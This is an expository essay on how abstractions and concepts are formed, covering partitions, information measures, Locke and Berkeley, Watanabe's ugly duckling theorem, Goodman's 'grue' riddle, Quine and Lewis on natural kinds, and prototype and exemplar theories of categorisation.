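# How concepts are formed from experience, and why the choice of abstraction matters for reasoning

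## What an abstraction is and why every reasoner needs one

An abstraction is a description that keeps some details of a thing and drops the rest, so that many different cases can be treated as the same. A road map shows which towns a road joins but leaves out the hedges along it. The word "mammal" keeps a few facts about an animal and drops its size, colour and habitat. "Abstraction" also means the act of forming such a description. Philosophers have argued for centuries over how the mind does this, psychologists study how children and adults sort things into kinds, and computer scientists write programs that look for useful groupings in raw data.

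The psychologist Barsalou counted six meanings of "abstraction", according to *Distributional Measures of Semantic Abstraction*, including separating a category from the settings in which it occurs, summarising a category's members, and the contrast between abstract and concrete. The same work cites a broader definition from Burgoon and colleagues, who treat abstraction as a reduction of information that makes knowledge easier to store and retrieve. This report uses a meaning close to theirs, which mathematics can define exactly.

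### Many cases, one description

An abstraction is a function *f* that gives each detailed case in a set X one label from a smaller set Y, with at least some cases sharing a label. Cases with the same label are equivalent, and this equivalence partitions X into cells that do not overlap and together cover all of X. *A Group-Theoretic Approach to Computational Abstraction* (Yu, Mineyev and Varshney, 2018) defines abstraction this way. In music, for example, the chords C-E-G and F-A-C belong to the same cell, the major triads, though they share only one note.

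The names of the cells don't matter. Yu and colleagues imagine a classifier that calls every man a woman and every woman a man. Its accuracy is zero, yet it divides the population in the same way as a perfect classifier. The cases don't have to be objects either. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes partitioning possibility, with boundaries around events and patterns as well as things. Each boundary marks what to group together for prediction.

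The same set can be abstracted in many ways. Given bats, dogs and eagles, a zoologist groups bats with dogs, as mammals, while someone interested in flight groups bats with eagles. Both partitions are correct. Some abstractions can be ordered from finer to coarser. Merging species gives genera, and merging genera gives families. But merging groups can't turn "mammals and birds" into "flyers and non-flyers", or the reverse, so neither partition is more abstract than the other. Applying both distinctions at once separates all three animals, while keeping together every pair that either partition puts together leaves all three in one group.

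### A bottle of air

The air in a one-litre bottle shows how much detail a successful abstraction can leave out. At room temperature and ordinary pressure, the bottle holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Even if each molecule were treated as a point, a full mechanical description would need three numbers for its position and three for its velocity. That is roughly 1.5 × 10²³ numbers, and collisions would make them out of date almost at once.

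Engineers can describe a gas with only a few numbers. Its temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules, and its pressure is the average force of their impacts per unit area of wall. Both are macro-variables, which group or average more detailed variables. They are related by the law PV = NkT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature above absolute zero and k a constant of nature. Warming a sealed bottle of gas from 20 °C to 50 °C therefore raises its pressure by about 10 per cent. An immense number of molecular arrangements fit the starting values, and the prediction holds for practically all of them.

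Temperature and pressure are enough only under some conditions and for some questions. Just after someone opens a valve, no single pressure describes the whole bottle. Temperature and pressure also leave out the details needed to predict which corner a whiff of perfume will reach first.

### Four things that abstraction is not

**Generalisation** extends a claim from examined cases to unexamined ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a girl who learns that her cat has a nictating membrane, which protects its eyes, and expects the neighbour's cat to have one too. Her inference relies on the abstraction "cat", but grouping the two animals as cats doesn't by itself imply anything about their eyes. Some groupings support hardly any generalisation. People whose surnames start with K form a clearly defined group, but a doctor who examines one of them learns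 almost nothing about the others.

**Idealisation** assumes something false for convenience, such as a frictionless plane. Frigg and Hartmann (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, use the standard model of the planets to show how idealisation differs from abstraction. The model gives each planet's position over time and leaves out nearly everything else about it, which is abstraction. It also treats the planets as perfect spheres, which is idealisation. Jones and Godfrey-Smith hold that an abstraction is incomplete but never false. Cartwright, Musgrave and Mäki disagree because they think an abstraction can misstate things, for example by neglecting a factor that has a causal effect.

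Scientific practice gives the dissenters some support. Sánchez-Dorado (2025), in *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking*, examines the maps of the Atlantic floor that the oceanographer Marie Tharp drew in the 1950s. Tharp left out the water, so she had to invent the look of a landscape nobody had seen, using sunlit shading and exaggerating heights forty times to make the mid-ocean ridge visible. Sánchez-Dorado also cites the philosopher Collin Rice's point that leaving the environment out of an account of development distorts the role of genes. The line between omission and distortion is therefore clear for a bare description but much less clear for a working model, where leaving out a cause often amounts to assuming that it has no effect. The bottle of air also involves both, since pressure and temperature omit detail, while PV = NkT further assumes that molecules take up no room and do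 not attract one another.

A term is **vague** if it has borderline cases. A man 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no measurement will settle it. "Prime number" covers infinitely many numbers but has no borderline cases, so a term can leave out a lot of detail without becoming vague. A partition assigns every case to exactly one cell, so treating most everyday words as partitions is a simplification. For example, people disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and the same person may answer differently on different occasions, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

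**Abstract objects** are things like numbers and pure sets, which, if they exist, are not concrete in the way that rocks and trees are. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether they exist, but a person can group bats with dogs without taking a side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects* (2001) describes a proposal, which goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, for introducing such objects by means of equivalence relations. For example, the direction of line *a* is the direction of line *b* if and only if the two lines are parallel. But the method, at least in its simple form, also yields concrete objects. Railway carriages count as equivalent when they are coupled together, and the object that this equivalence yields is a train, so sorting cases into groups does not by itself produce an abstract object.

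### Concepts, categories and hidden quantities

A *representation* is any internal state that a mind or machine uses to stand for something, such as a pattern of activity in a brain or an artificial neural network. A *concept* is a representation that lets a reasoner treat many things as the same kind, and a *category* is the set of things to which the concept applies. For example, a toddler's concept of a cat is in the toddler's head, but it applies to a category that includes cats that died before the toddler was born. A *feature* is a property that a reasoner uses to describe and compare cases, such as having whiskers. A toddler and a vet may have different concepts of a cat because they rely on quite different features, even if they pick out nearly the same animals.

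Some useful groupings rest on features that nobody can observe directly. A *latent variable* is a quantity that a reasoner posits to explain or summarise what it does observe. Eva, Ried and colleagues (2022), in *How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables*, built a simulated world that contains such variables. Their learner meets 27 objects, which it knows only by the numbers 1 to 27. In each round it receives one object, chooses one of six experiments, predicts which of three outcomes will follow, and earns a reward if it is right. Unknown to the learner, every object has a mass, a size and an electric charge. Each of these quantities has three possible values and determines the results of two experiments. Mass, for example, determines how far the object stretches a spring and how it moves when something hits it.

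A learner that has worked out that something like mass exists can hang a new object from the spring and predict how it will respond to a blow, instead of memorising all 162 pairings of object and experiment. Eva and colleagues found that agents which had identified the hidden variables were noticeably better at applying their knowledge to new experiences. The simulated world made this easier, since its experiments gave the same result each time and each tested a single variable. Still, the result shows that a latent variable lets a learner use a few tests to predict the results of many others.

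### Why a reasoner has to choose

Three objects can be partitioned into groups in five ways: all together, all apart, or any one of the three separated from the other two. Four objects can be partitioned in 15 ways, and ten in 115,975. Twenty can be partitioned in 51,724,158,235,372 ways, according to *Bell or exponential numbers*, an entry in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

The growth has a simple source. Write B(n) for the number of partitions of n objects, and add one more object to the set. Some number *k* of the old objects will not share a cell with the newcomer. There are C(n, k) ways to pick which ones (C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*) and B(k) ways to partition them among themselves. Summing over every *k* from 0 to n gives

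B(n + 1) = Σ C(n, k) × B(k).

With three old objects the sum is 1 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 15. Every new object multiplies the possibilities, and observation reduces them slowly. If a learner finds out for certain that two of its ten objects belong together, it can treat the pair as one object, but that still leaves nine objects to sort and 21,147 possible partitions.

A learner therefore needs something besides the observations to favour some groupings over others. This is its *inductive bias*, a tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Yu and colleagues say that nearly all programs for learning concepts depend on preferences that designers built in by hand, whether as rules, probabilities, chosen features or the layout of a neural network. Their own program groups things by symmetry. For example, it puts two polygons in the same cell if sliding and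 turning can make them coincide, and allowing changes of scale as well gives a coarser partition. Grouping by symmetry is still an inductive bias, but it is less tied to one subject than most, since they carried the method over from geometry to music.

A reasoner cannot avoid choosing an abstraction by keeping every detail. The finest partition puts each case in its own cell. Because no experience repeats in all its particulars, a reasoner who used this partition would never find a past case that matched the present one. Unlimited memory would not help much, because the reasoner would still need a rule for deciding which stored cases bear on the new one, and that rule would in effect group them. The coarsest partition puts every case in one cell. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2019) warn in *The Value of Abstraction* that a learning system that favors simplicity, with nothing to check it, would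 compress everything into a single undifferentiated representation, which cannot support good decisions.

Real reasoners also have little time, memory and data. Ho and colleagues describe a hiker who is west of a river at sunset and has a camp on the east side. The hiker plans to cross the river and then walk towards the camp. "West of the river" covers thousands of exact positions, and "cross the river" covers many ways of moving one's legs. Planning the same trip step by step, down to the angle of each knee, is hopeless, because the learning and computation required grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Zucker (2003), in *A grounded theory of abstraction in artificial intelligence*, reports that artificial intelligence researchers define abstraction as a mapping that reduces the computation a task requires.

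### Measuring what a grouping keeps

Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures how much detail an abstraction keeps. The *entropy* of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, which one well-chosen yes-or-no question removes. If the possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. For eight equally likely states, the entropy is 3 bits, and three questions that each halve the remaining possibilities identify the state.

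If the eight states are sorted into two groups of four, someone who learns only the group still has four equally likely states to choose between, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. *Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, so the mutual information between group and state is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, and the grouping discards the other 2. A grouping with one state on its own and seven together keeps only about 0.54 bits, because most of the time the state is one of the seven, and learning that rules out only one state.

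The number measures how much detail survives, not which detail. There are 35 ways to split eight states into two groups of four, and every one of them keeps exactly 1 bit. Suppose four of the states mean rain tomorrow and the other four mean a dry day. One split separates wet from dry perfectly, so it keeps the whole bit of information about the weather. Sixteen splits keep about 0.19 bits of it. The remaining eighteen put two wet states and two dry ones in each group, so learning the group gives no information about the weather.

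So a reasoner can discard the same amount of detail and end up with either everything it needs or nothing useful. How do people and machines arrive at their groupings, when there are far more possible groupings than the evidence can decide between? What makes one grouping better than another for predicting, planning or changing what happens, and would different minds settle on the same ones? What goes wrong, for the reasoner and for others who rely on the result, when the grouping is bad?

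## Leaving out the differences: Locke, Berkeley and the problem of which similarities count

One theory is that people form groupings by comparing things and leaving out the differences. Such theories go back at least to Aristotle, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley*. The version that drew the most famous criticism is in the English philosopher John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2* (1689; online edition 2004).

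### Locke: drop what differs, keep what is common

Locke begins by asking why most words are general when everything that exists is a particular thing. He answers that they have to be general, because nobody could remember a separate name for every sheep, crow and leaf, and a listener who had never met a particular crow would learn nothing from hearing its name. Locke notes that people do use proper names where they often need to single out individuals, as jockeys do with their horses.

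Locke held that general words stand for general ideas, and that a child forms a general idea in four steps, adding nothing new at any of them. At first the child has ideas only of particular people, such as a nurse and a mother, and each idea is like a picture of one person. The child then meets more people and notices that they resemble one another in shape and several other qualities. Next the child leaves out of the ideas of Peter, James, Mary and Jane whatever is peculiar to each, and keeps what they have in common. Finally, the child gives this general idea the name "man", which in Locke's English applied to women as well as men.

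The same procedure can be repeated on the ideas it produces. Someone who compares the idea of a man with the idea of a horse can drop the shape and keep a body with life, sense and spontaneous motion, which is the idea of an animal. Dropping sense and spontaneous motion gives the idea of a living thing, and further omissions give "body", "substance" and finally "thing". Each omission makes the grouping coarser, and the groupings that result depend on what the thinker omits.

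Locke accepts that nature makes many things alike, especially animals and plants. But he thinks it is people who sort them into kinds, guided by the likenesses they observe. His evidence is that people disagree about how to sort. What one person calls covetousness another does not, and people had even disputed whether a human fetus was a man and whether to baptise it. A child who has noticed only gold's shining yellow will call the same colour in a peacock's tail gold too, while better observers add great weight, then the capacity to melt, then malleability. Locke calls the set of features by which people apply a name the *nominal essence*, and the inner constitution that produces those features the *real essence*. Nobody in Locke's day knew the real essence of gold, so people called a ring gold because of its colour, weight and behaviour in a furnace.

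The third step of Locke's recipe, "keep what is common", retains too much, and Locke gives no rule for deciding which similarities to leave out. Peter, James, Mary and Jane share many features that are not part of anyone's concept of a human being. For example, all four weigh less than a tonne and were born after the fall of Rome. Meeting more people would remove some of these accidental similarities but not all of them, since everyone the child could ever meet was born after the fall of Rome.

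### Berkeley's triangle

A different criticism, from George Berkeley, made Locke's account notorious. In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), Berkeley attacked a passage in which Locke stresses how hard abstract ideas are to form. Locke's example is the general idea of a triangle, which must be neither right-angled nor oblique, neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once".

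Berkeley asks readers to look in their own minds for an idea that fits this description. He could imagine a man with two heads, or a man's upper half joined to the body of a horse, but any man he imagined had a particular colour and height. His failure to find such an idea is weak evidence on its own, as the Internet Encyclopedia article points out, because other people may be able to form ideas that he can't. The charge of inconsistency, which Berkeley calls the "killing blow" in his notebooks, is more serious. A triangle can't have three equal sides and three unequal sides, so it can't be of every kind at once. Its sides must also have particular lengths, so it can't be of no kind. Berkeley also jokes that if abstract ideas take as much effort as Locke supposes, two children could not chat about their sugar-plums and rattles until they had "tacked together numberless inconsistencies".

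Berkeley accepts that people think in general terms. He proposes that an idea which is particular in itself becomes general when a thinker uses it as a sign for all other particular ideas of the same sort. A geometer showing how to cut a line in half may draw a black line an inch long. That line stands for every line, whatever its colour or length, and what the geometer proves about it holds for all of them.

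Suppose a geometer draws a right-angled isosceles triangle and proves that its angles add up to two right angles. Berkeley says we can know that the result holds for triangles of other shapes because the proof doesn't use the right angle or the equal sides. The usual proof starts with a line drawn through one corner, parallel to the opposite side. Three angles now lie next to each other along that line, and together they make two right angles. The middle one is the triangle's own angle at that corner, and the outer two equal the triangle's other angles, because a line that crosses two parallels makes equal alternate angles with them. No step depends on the triangle's shape. A proof of Pythagoras's theorem does use the right angle, so its result can't be extended to other triangles in the same way.

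In a passage added to a later edition, Berkeley grants that a person may consider a figure merely as triangular, without attending to its particular angles or sides. "So far he may abstract," he writes, but he still denies that anyone can form the inconsistent abstract idea of a triangle. This is a large concession, because anyone who attends only to a figure's being triangular is already abstracting, by treating many different figures as the same.

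Connolly, in *Berkeley and Locke*, thinks that the two philosophers mean different things by "idea". Berkeley always means something like a perception or a mental picture, while Locke means any unit of mental content and is interested in what ideas do. An adult who sees an animal can say almost at once that it is a dog or a penguin. Locke infers that the mind must have some standard for sorting what it meets, but this inference doesn't require the standard to be a picture of a dog with no particular colour. Locke also describes the generality of an idea as a "capacity" to represent many particulars, which fits Connolly's reading.

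On this reading the contradiction largely disappears. A picture of a triangle has to show sides of some length, but a description can leave the length out. Elsewhere Locke defines a triangle as a figure including a space between three lines, and Berkeley's own definition, a plane surface bounded by three straight lines, is practically the same. Berkeley even remarks that the definition leaves open whether the surface is large or small, black or white. Locke's phrase "all and none" was unlucky because it makes leaving a feature out sound like representing a thing that lacks it. Berkeley was right about mental pictures and right to attack the phrase, but his objection does not apply to a capacity to sort.

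Berkeley's own theory also needs such a capacity. A particular idea is supposed to stand for all others "of the same sort", and Connolly asks what determines the sort. Why does the idea of Fido stand for Lassie and Rex, rather than for Lassie, this morning's banana and a car? In geometry Berkeley has a good answer, since the proof determines which features matter. But without a proof, a person who wants to know whether other dogs will like Fido's food has to decide beforehand which of Fido's features to attend to.

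### Geach: to notice redness is already to have the concept

Peter Geach, a British philosopher writing in the 1950s, thought this difficulty ruined the whole approach. He called the approach *abstractionism*, the view that a person acquires a concept by singling out a recurring feature of experience and ignoring whatever accompanies it. Suppose a child is to get the concept "red" from a cherry, a brick and a postbox. All three are red, but they are also coloured, solid and smaller than a house. To pick out the redness, the child must treat the objects as alike in being red. Having the concept is what enables a person to do that, so the child would already need the concept in order to acquire it.

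For example, we cannot see a cherry's colour separately from its redness. If we leave out everything that makes the colour red instead of green, we have no colour left to look at.

Geach thought that abstractionism did even worse with other concepts. No feature of a scene is what all uses of "not" or "or" have in common, and he had no patience with the suggestion that people derive these concepts from the feelings that the words arouse. With numbers, the theory predicts the wrong order of events. If children got their number concepts by looking at groups of three and groups of four, they ought to count objects before they could count in the abstract, but in fact they learn to recite the numerals first. (Jerry Fodor later argued that a related circle threatens any account of how people learn a wholly new concept.)

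How much the circle proves depends on what counts as a concept. For Geach, a concept is an ability that a person exercises in making judgements and shows mainly by using words intelligently, and he sees no reason to credit animals with it. Yet pigeons can learn to peck at red discs and leave green ones alone. So a creature can respond to redness without having a concept of red in Geach's sense, and a defender of Locke can say that children begin with such selective responses and build concepts out of them. This avoids the circle, but the defender must then accept that some features stand out to the child before the child compares anything, so comparison can't be what makes them stand out.

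### The ugly duckling

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that things can't be grouped by counting the properties each pair shares and putting together the pairs with the highest counts. He named the result the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story. A swan looks more like another swan than like a duckling, but a count of shared properties can't explain how a child could group the swans together without special help.

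Three birds are enough to prove it. One white swan stands on the left bank of a river and another white swan on the right bank. A brown duckling stands on the left bank. Treat two predicates as the same if they are true of exactly the same birds. A predicate may be true or false of each bird, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible predicates:

| Predicate | Left swan | Right swan | Duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
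| is white and not white | no | no | no |
| is white and on the left bank | yes | no | no |
| is on the right bank | no | yes | no |
| is brown | no | no | yes |
| is white | yes | yes | no |
| is on the left bank | yes | no | yes |
| is white or on the left bank, but not both | no | yes | yes |
| is white or brown | yes | yes | yes |

Every pair of birds shares exactly two predicates. One is "is white or brown", which is true of all three birds. The other is "is white" for the two swans, "is on the left bank" for the left swan and the duckling, and "is white or on the left bank, but not both" for the right swan and the duckling. Counting differences doesn't distinguish the pairs either, since in every pair two predicates are true only of one bird and two only of the other.

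For any number n of objects, a predicate that is true of two chosen objects may be true or false of each of the remaining n − 2, so the two share 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ predicates. With ten objects, any two share 256 of the 1,024 predicates. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, measures resemblance by dividing the number of properties two objects share by the number that at least one of them has. For any two different objects in a finite world, the result is one third.

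Which predicates look compound depends on which words a language starts with. Most people first object that "white or on the left bank, but not both" is an artificial compound of two genuine predicates. But let "wheft" be a simple word for birds that are white or on the left bank, but not both. A person who grew up with "wheft" and "on the left bank" would have to explain "white" as "wheft or on the left bank, but not both", and the definition would be correct for all three birds. Each word can be defined from the other in the same way, so logic alone can't show that "white" is the genuine predicate.

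Blumson considers whether counting shared properties would work with a stricter list. Removing predicates that are true of nothing makes no difference, because no bird had them anyway. Allowing only the most specific predicates, each true of a single bird in this example, leaves no two birds with anything in common. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong proposed a list between these two, which excludes negative properties and "or" properties but allows two properties of the same thing to combine with "and". That list fails too. Suppose that "red" and "square" are both on it and that some object is both. Then "red and square" is also on the list. But "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or else red and square", which Armstrong's rule bans because it joins two listed properties with "or". Each object ends up with at most one property, and any two different objects resemble each other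 to degree zero.

Blumson's own solution is to let some properties count more than others. If "is white" has a weight of 3 and every other predicate in the table has a weight of 1, the two swans resemble each other to degree 4/8 and each resembles the duckling to degree 2/8, which matches common sense. But the calculation works equally well if "is on the left bank" gets the weight of 3 instead, and then the left swan and the duckling are the closest pair.

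The weights do not follow from logical form either. Suppose that "red" and "yellow" have the same weight, and so do "orange" and "purple". Blumson observes that "red or orange" should still count for more than "yellow or purple", because red and orange things look alike. Both phrases have the same structure, so the difference in weight must come from the colours themselves or from the viewer's eyes.

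The theorem applies to resemblance measured by counting shared properties, but there are other measures. A biologist could record each bird's weight and wingspan, plot the birds as points and measure resemblance by the distance between them. The choice of what to measure and on what scales still gives some properties more weight than others. Switching wingspan from metres to centimetres stretches one axis a hundredfold and can change which birds are neighbours. Blumson quotes the philosophers of biology James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny, who conclude from arguments of this kind that it is hopeless to build a classification on overall similarity. That seems right if "overall" means that no similarity counts for more than any other. But it is no objection to classification by descent, for example, which openly picks out one respect in which organisms can be alike.

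Locke relied on the likenesses that people observe among things to guide their sorting. But likeness can guide sorting only after something has given some features more weight than others.

### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, reached a similar problem by thinking about prediction. His argument, for which he invented the word "grue", starts from the ordinary idea that seeing many green emeralds is a reason to expect more. *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a text on the University of Notre Dame's website, uses a sample of a thousand emeralds. The argument goes as follows, with 2030 as the cut-off date.

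1. A generalisation gains support from its observed instances, and equally many instances give equal support.
2. People have examined a thousand emeralds, all before 2030, and every one was green.
3. By definition, an object is *grue* if and only if it is green and someone examined it before 2030, or it is blue and nobody examined it before 2030.
4. By 2 and 3, every one of the thousand emeralds was grue.
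5. By 1, the sample supports "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" equally.
6. If all emeralds are green, an emerald that a miner first digs up in 2031 will be green. If all emeralds are grue, it will be blue.
7. So the thousand green emeralds support the prediction of a blue emerald as strongly as the prediction of a green one.

Nobody accepts the conclusion, but the definition is clear and the steps from it are valid. The definition doesn't require any stone to change colour at midnight, since an emerald examined in 2020 is permanently grue and stays green. The premise to give up is that all generalisations gain support from their instances. Only some do, and which ones do depends on their predicates. Goodman calls a predicate *projectible* if its past instances support predictions about new ones. His riddle is to explain why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not.

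Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" for mentioning a date, because which words mention a date depends on which words a speaker starts with. His argument works like the one about "wheft". Call an object *bleen* if it is blue and someone examined it before 2030, or green and nobody did. A speaker who starts with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", as "grue if someone examined it before 2030, and otherwise bleen". Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proved a general theorem that covers both "grue" and the ugly duckling.

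Appealing to the uniformity of nature doesn't help much, because anyone who expects the future to resemble the past must first say in which respects, and that was the original question. Gemes (1987) points out that if some emeralds exist after the date in the definition (Gemes used the year 2000), it can't be true both that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue. Nature therefore can't stay uniform with respect to both predicates.

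Frank Jackson, an Australian philosopher, argued in 1975 that the riddle rests on a mistake. Every emerald in the sample is grue only because someone examined it in time. Had nobody examined those emeralds, they would still have been green, so they would not have been grue. Jackson held that a sample is no guide to other cases if its members have the property in question only because of how they got into the sample. This is good advice for any scientist, but applying it here requires already believing that an unexamined emerald would have stayed green. A convinced user of "grue" believes that it would have stayed grue, and hence been blue. Jackson's rule therefore explains how people who sort by colour avoid concluding that unexamined emeralds are grue, but not why they should sort by colour.

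### Habit, evolution or nature?

Goodman's own solution relies on how people have made predictions in the past. They have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so "green" is better *entrenched*. When two generalisations fit the evidence equally well but conflict about new cases, a reasoner should prefer the one whose predicates are better entrenched. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman (1983) admired David Hume for tracing prediction to habit and called Hume's answer "refreshingly non-cosmic". Entrenchment likewise explains why speakers with a shared history of prediction agree so readily about emeralds, without making any claim about the ultimate structure of the world.

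Goodman's rule assumes that a habit of prediction deserves trust. Past success can't justify that trust, because before 2030 anyone predicting "grue" would have been right about emeralds exactly as often as anyone predicting "green". The two words' records differ only in how often people have used them, so a community that had always spoken of "grue" could follow the rule faithfully and expect blue emeralds. New scientific terms raise another difficulty because they have no record of use at first, although Goodman allowed them to inherit some entrenchment from related older terms. Howard Kahane, in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (online edition 2022), argued that the theory fails as a solution. The theory is better at describing how people choose between predicates than at justifying their choice.

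In *Natural Kinds*, Willard Van Orman Quine (1969) looked further back than the history of language and connected the riddle with "an innate flair that we have for natural kinds". On Quine's view, people are born with a rough spacing of qualities, so that one shade of green strikes an infant as closer to another green than to blue. Natural selection shaped this spacing, because people who grouped poisonous berries with nourishing ones left fewer descendants. Green things lie close together in the inherited spacing, but grue things, which include both green and blue emeralds, do not.

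Quine also discusses a second puzzle, from the philosopher Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "All non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf is an instance of the second statement, so it should also support the first, but it seems absurd that a leaf could be evidence about ravens. Quine argues that the negation of a projectible predicate need not be projectible. Black things may form a kind, but non-black things include leaves, snow and postboxes, which our innate sense of similarity does not group together.

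This account explains how infants can treat some things as alike before they have any words. It also gives a reason, missing from Geach's circle, why some features stand out before a child has concepts. Finally, it explains why people agree about "green" without having agreed on any rule.

But it assumes that a similarity space which worked in the past will go on working. Up to 2030, creatures that sorted by grue would have eaten the same berries and left as many descendants as creatures that sorted by green, and selection can't act on a difference that hasn't appeared yet. Quine would not have been much troubled by this, because he wanted to explain within science why human induction works as well as it does and didn't expect to justify induction to someone who doubted all of it. A more practical limit is that selection shaped our sense of similarity for survival. Colour is a useful guide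 to ripe fruit but matters little in theoretical physics, and whales look like fish though they are mammals. Quine held that science starts from innate similarity and gradually replaces it with better groupings.

The American philosopher David Lewis thought the world itself determines which similarities count. If every set of things has a corresponding property, he wrote in 1983, then any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or utterly unlike. So properties in this broad sense "do nothing to capture facts of resemblance" (quoted by Blumson). Lewis concluded that a small minority of properties are *natural*, whatever anyone thinks or says, and that things resemble each other because they share these properties. His examples came from physics, such as the mass and charge of particles. Other properties are more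 or less natural, depending on how complicated a definition they need in terms of the basic ones. "Grue" is less natural than green because its definition combines those of green and blue and adds a condition about who examined what and when.

If Lewis is right, "green" and "grue" are symmetrical only in how they can be defined. The grue-speaking community's language is as consistent as anyone else's, but it groups together things that are in fact unlike. Its members would be making a mistake even if none of them ever found out, a conclusion that neither Goodman nor Quine can draw. Lewis's view also allows that quite different minds could discover the same groupings. The natural abstraction hypothesis, a recent conjecture from AI research, makes this idea testable.

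Lewis's main assumption is that properties have an objective ranking by naturalness, which he defends by its usefulness in philosophy. His view also requires that people have some way to find out which properties rank highly. Quine's evolutionary story might supply one, if natural selection favoured creatures that could detect the more natural properties around them, and the two views fit together better than the differences between Lewis and Quine suggest. A third assumption is that natural properties are the ones that make for good predictions, but the notion of naturalness doesn't rule out a world in which the emeralds that miners dig up after 2030 are blue.

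Blumson, following the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, raises another problem with the examples from physics, which is that ordinary objects do not usually resemble each other in their fundamental physical properties. A swan and a duckling both consist of electrons and quarks, but so does the river. Defining "swan" in terms of mass, charge and spin would take a very long formula, perhaps longer than the formula for some grue-like kind that no biologist would use. Even a complete ranking would not settle whether a bat belongs with dogs or with eagles, because that depends on what someone wants to know.

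## How people learn categories: definitions, prototypes, stored examples and theories

Psychologists often study concept formation with invented categories, so that they know exactly which examples each learner has seen. Four accounts of what people learn came out of this work. In the oldest account, people learn a definition. In the three rival accounts, they learn a typical case, a store of remembered examples, or an explanation of why certain features go together.

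### Definitions

Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin published the classic study in 1956. They laid out 81 cards that differed in shape, colour, number of shapes and number of borders, with three values of each. The experimenter had a rule in mind, such as "red and square", and pointed out one card that fitted it. The participant then chose other cards one at a time, heard whether each fitted, and tried to work out the rule.

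If the rule joins features with "and", each of the first card's four features either matters or doesn't, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 possible rules (counting the trivial rule that every card fits). Some participants used the efficient method of changing one feature at a time. Suppose the first card shows two red squares and one border. The participant tries two green squares with one border. If that card also fits, colour doesn't matter; if not, the rule requires red. Four such tests, one for each feature, always identify the rule. Participants found rules with "or" much harder.

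Goodman (the cognitive scientist, not the inventor of "grue") and Tenenbaum (2008) describe this tradition as treating learning more like solving a puzzle by deduction than like inferring from uncertain evidence. One of the tradition's main aims was to use the complexity of a concept's formula to predict how hard the concept is to learn.

Everyday categories don't fit the definitional account well. Some members seem to be better examples than others, even though all of them would satisfy a definition equally. Medin and Schaffer (1978) point out in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* that cows seem to be better examples of mammals than whales are. People also confirm that a robin is a bird more quickly than they confirm that a less typical bird is one, and they rely on features such as flying, which penguins can't do.

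### Prototypes

In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how good an example each item was of its category. People largely agreed with one another, rating robins near the top of the birds and penguins near the bottom. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis also found that the highest-rated members of a category shared the most features with other members. Researchers now compare language models with these ratings.

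These results suggest that people average the examples they meet into a *prototype*, and put each new item in the category whose prototype is nearest. Michael Posner and Steven Keele tested the idea in 1968 with random patterns of dots. They shifted the dots to make distorted versions of each pattern, and taught people to sort the distortions without showing them the originals. Medin and Schaffer's review of this and similar experiments found that people sort an unseen original almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they practised on. After several days, they have forgotten more about the practised patterns than about the original.

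Typicality ratings are weaker evidence for prototypes than they seem. People rate 3 as a better odd number than 447, even though they know what makes a number odd. Such ratings may partly measure how easily an example comes to mind.

An average also loses information. People know that small spoons are usually metal and large ones are often wooden. The average spoon would be medium-sized, part metal and part wood, and nobody could recover the link between size and material from it.

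### Stored examples

Medin and Schaffer proposed that people store the examples themselves, or *exemplars*, and don't need an average. A new item brings similar exemplars to mind. In their model, the probability that a person puts the item in category A is the item's total similarity to the stored members of A, divided by its total similarity to all the stored examples.

The similarity of two items starts at 1 and is multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 for each feature on which they differ. One important difference can therefore make similarity low even when the items share many features. A shop mannequin is like a person in shape, size and clothing, but people don't classify it as a person because it isn't alive.

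Medin and Schaffer tested this idea against the prototype theory by having 32 volunteers learn to sort nine cards showing geometric figures into two categories. The figures differed in colour, form, size and number, and each feature had two values, written here as 1 and 0. Category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111. Category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The prototype of A is 1111, since 1 is the more common value of every feature in that category.

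Card 1110 matches the prototype on three features and card 1010 on only two of those three, so any prototype account, however it weights the features, predicts that 1110 is at least as easy to learn. But 1010 differs by a single feature from two cards in A and none in B, while 1110 differs by a single feature from one card in A and two in B. The exemplar account therefore predicts that 1010 is easier. Volunteers made an average of 3.3 errors on 1010 and 4.9 on 1110.

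Suppose that every mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3. The similarities between 1110 and the stored examples then add up to 1.57 for category A and 0.64 for category B, so a person should sort 1110 correctly 71 per cent of the time. The figure is 85 per cent for 1010 and 86 per cent for 1111, which nobody saw in training. A memory that contains no average can thus produce the effect that had suggested an average, because the prototype is close to many stored examples. In a later test, every volunteer mistook 1111 for a card they had already seen, but they also made this mistake with most of the other new cards.

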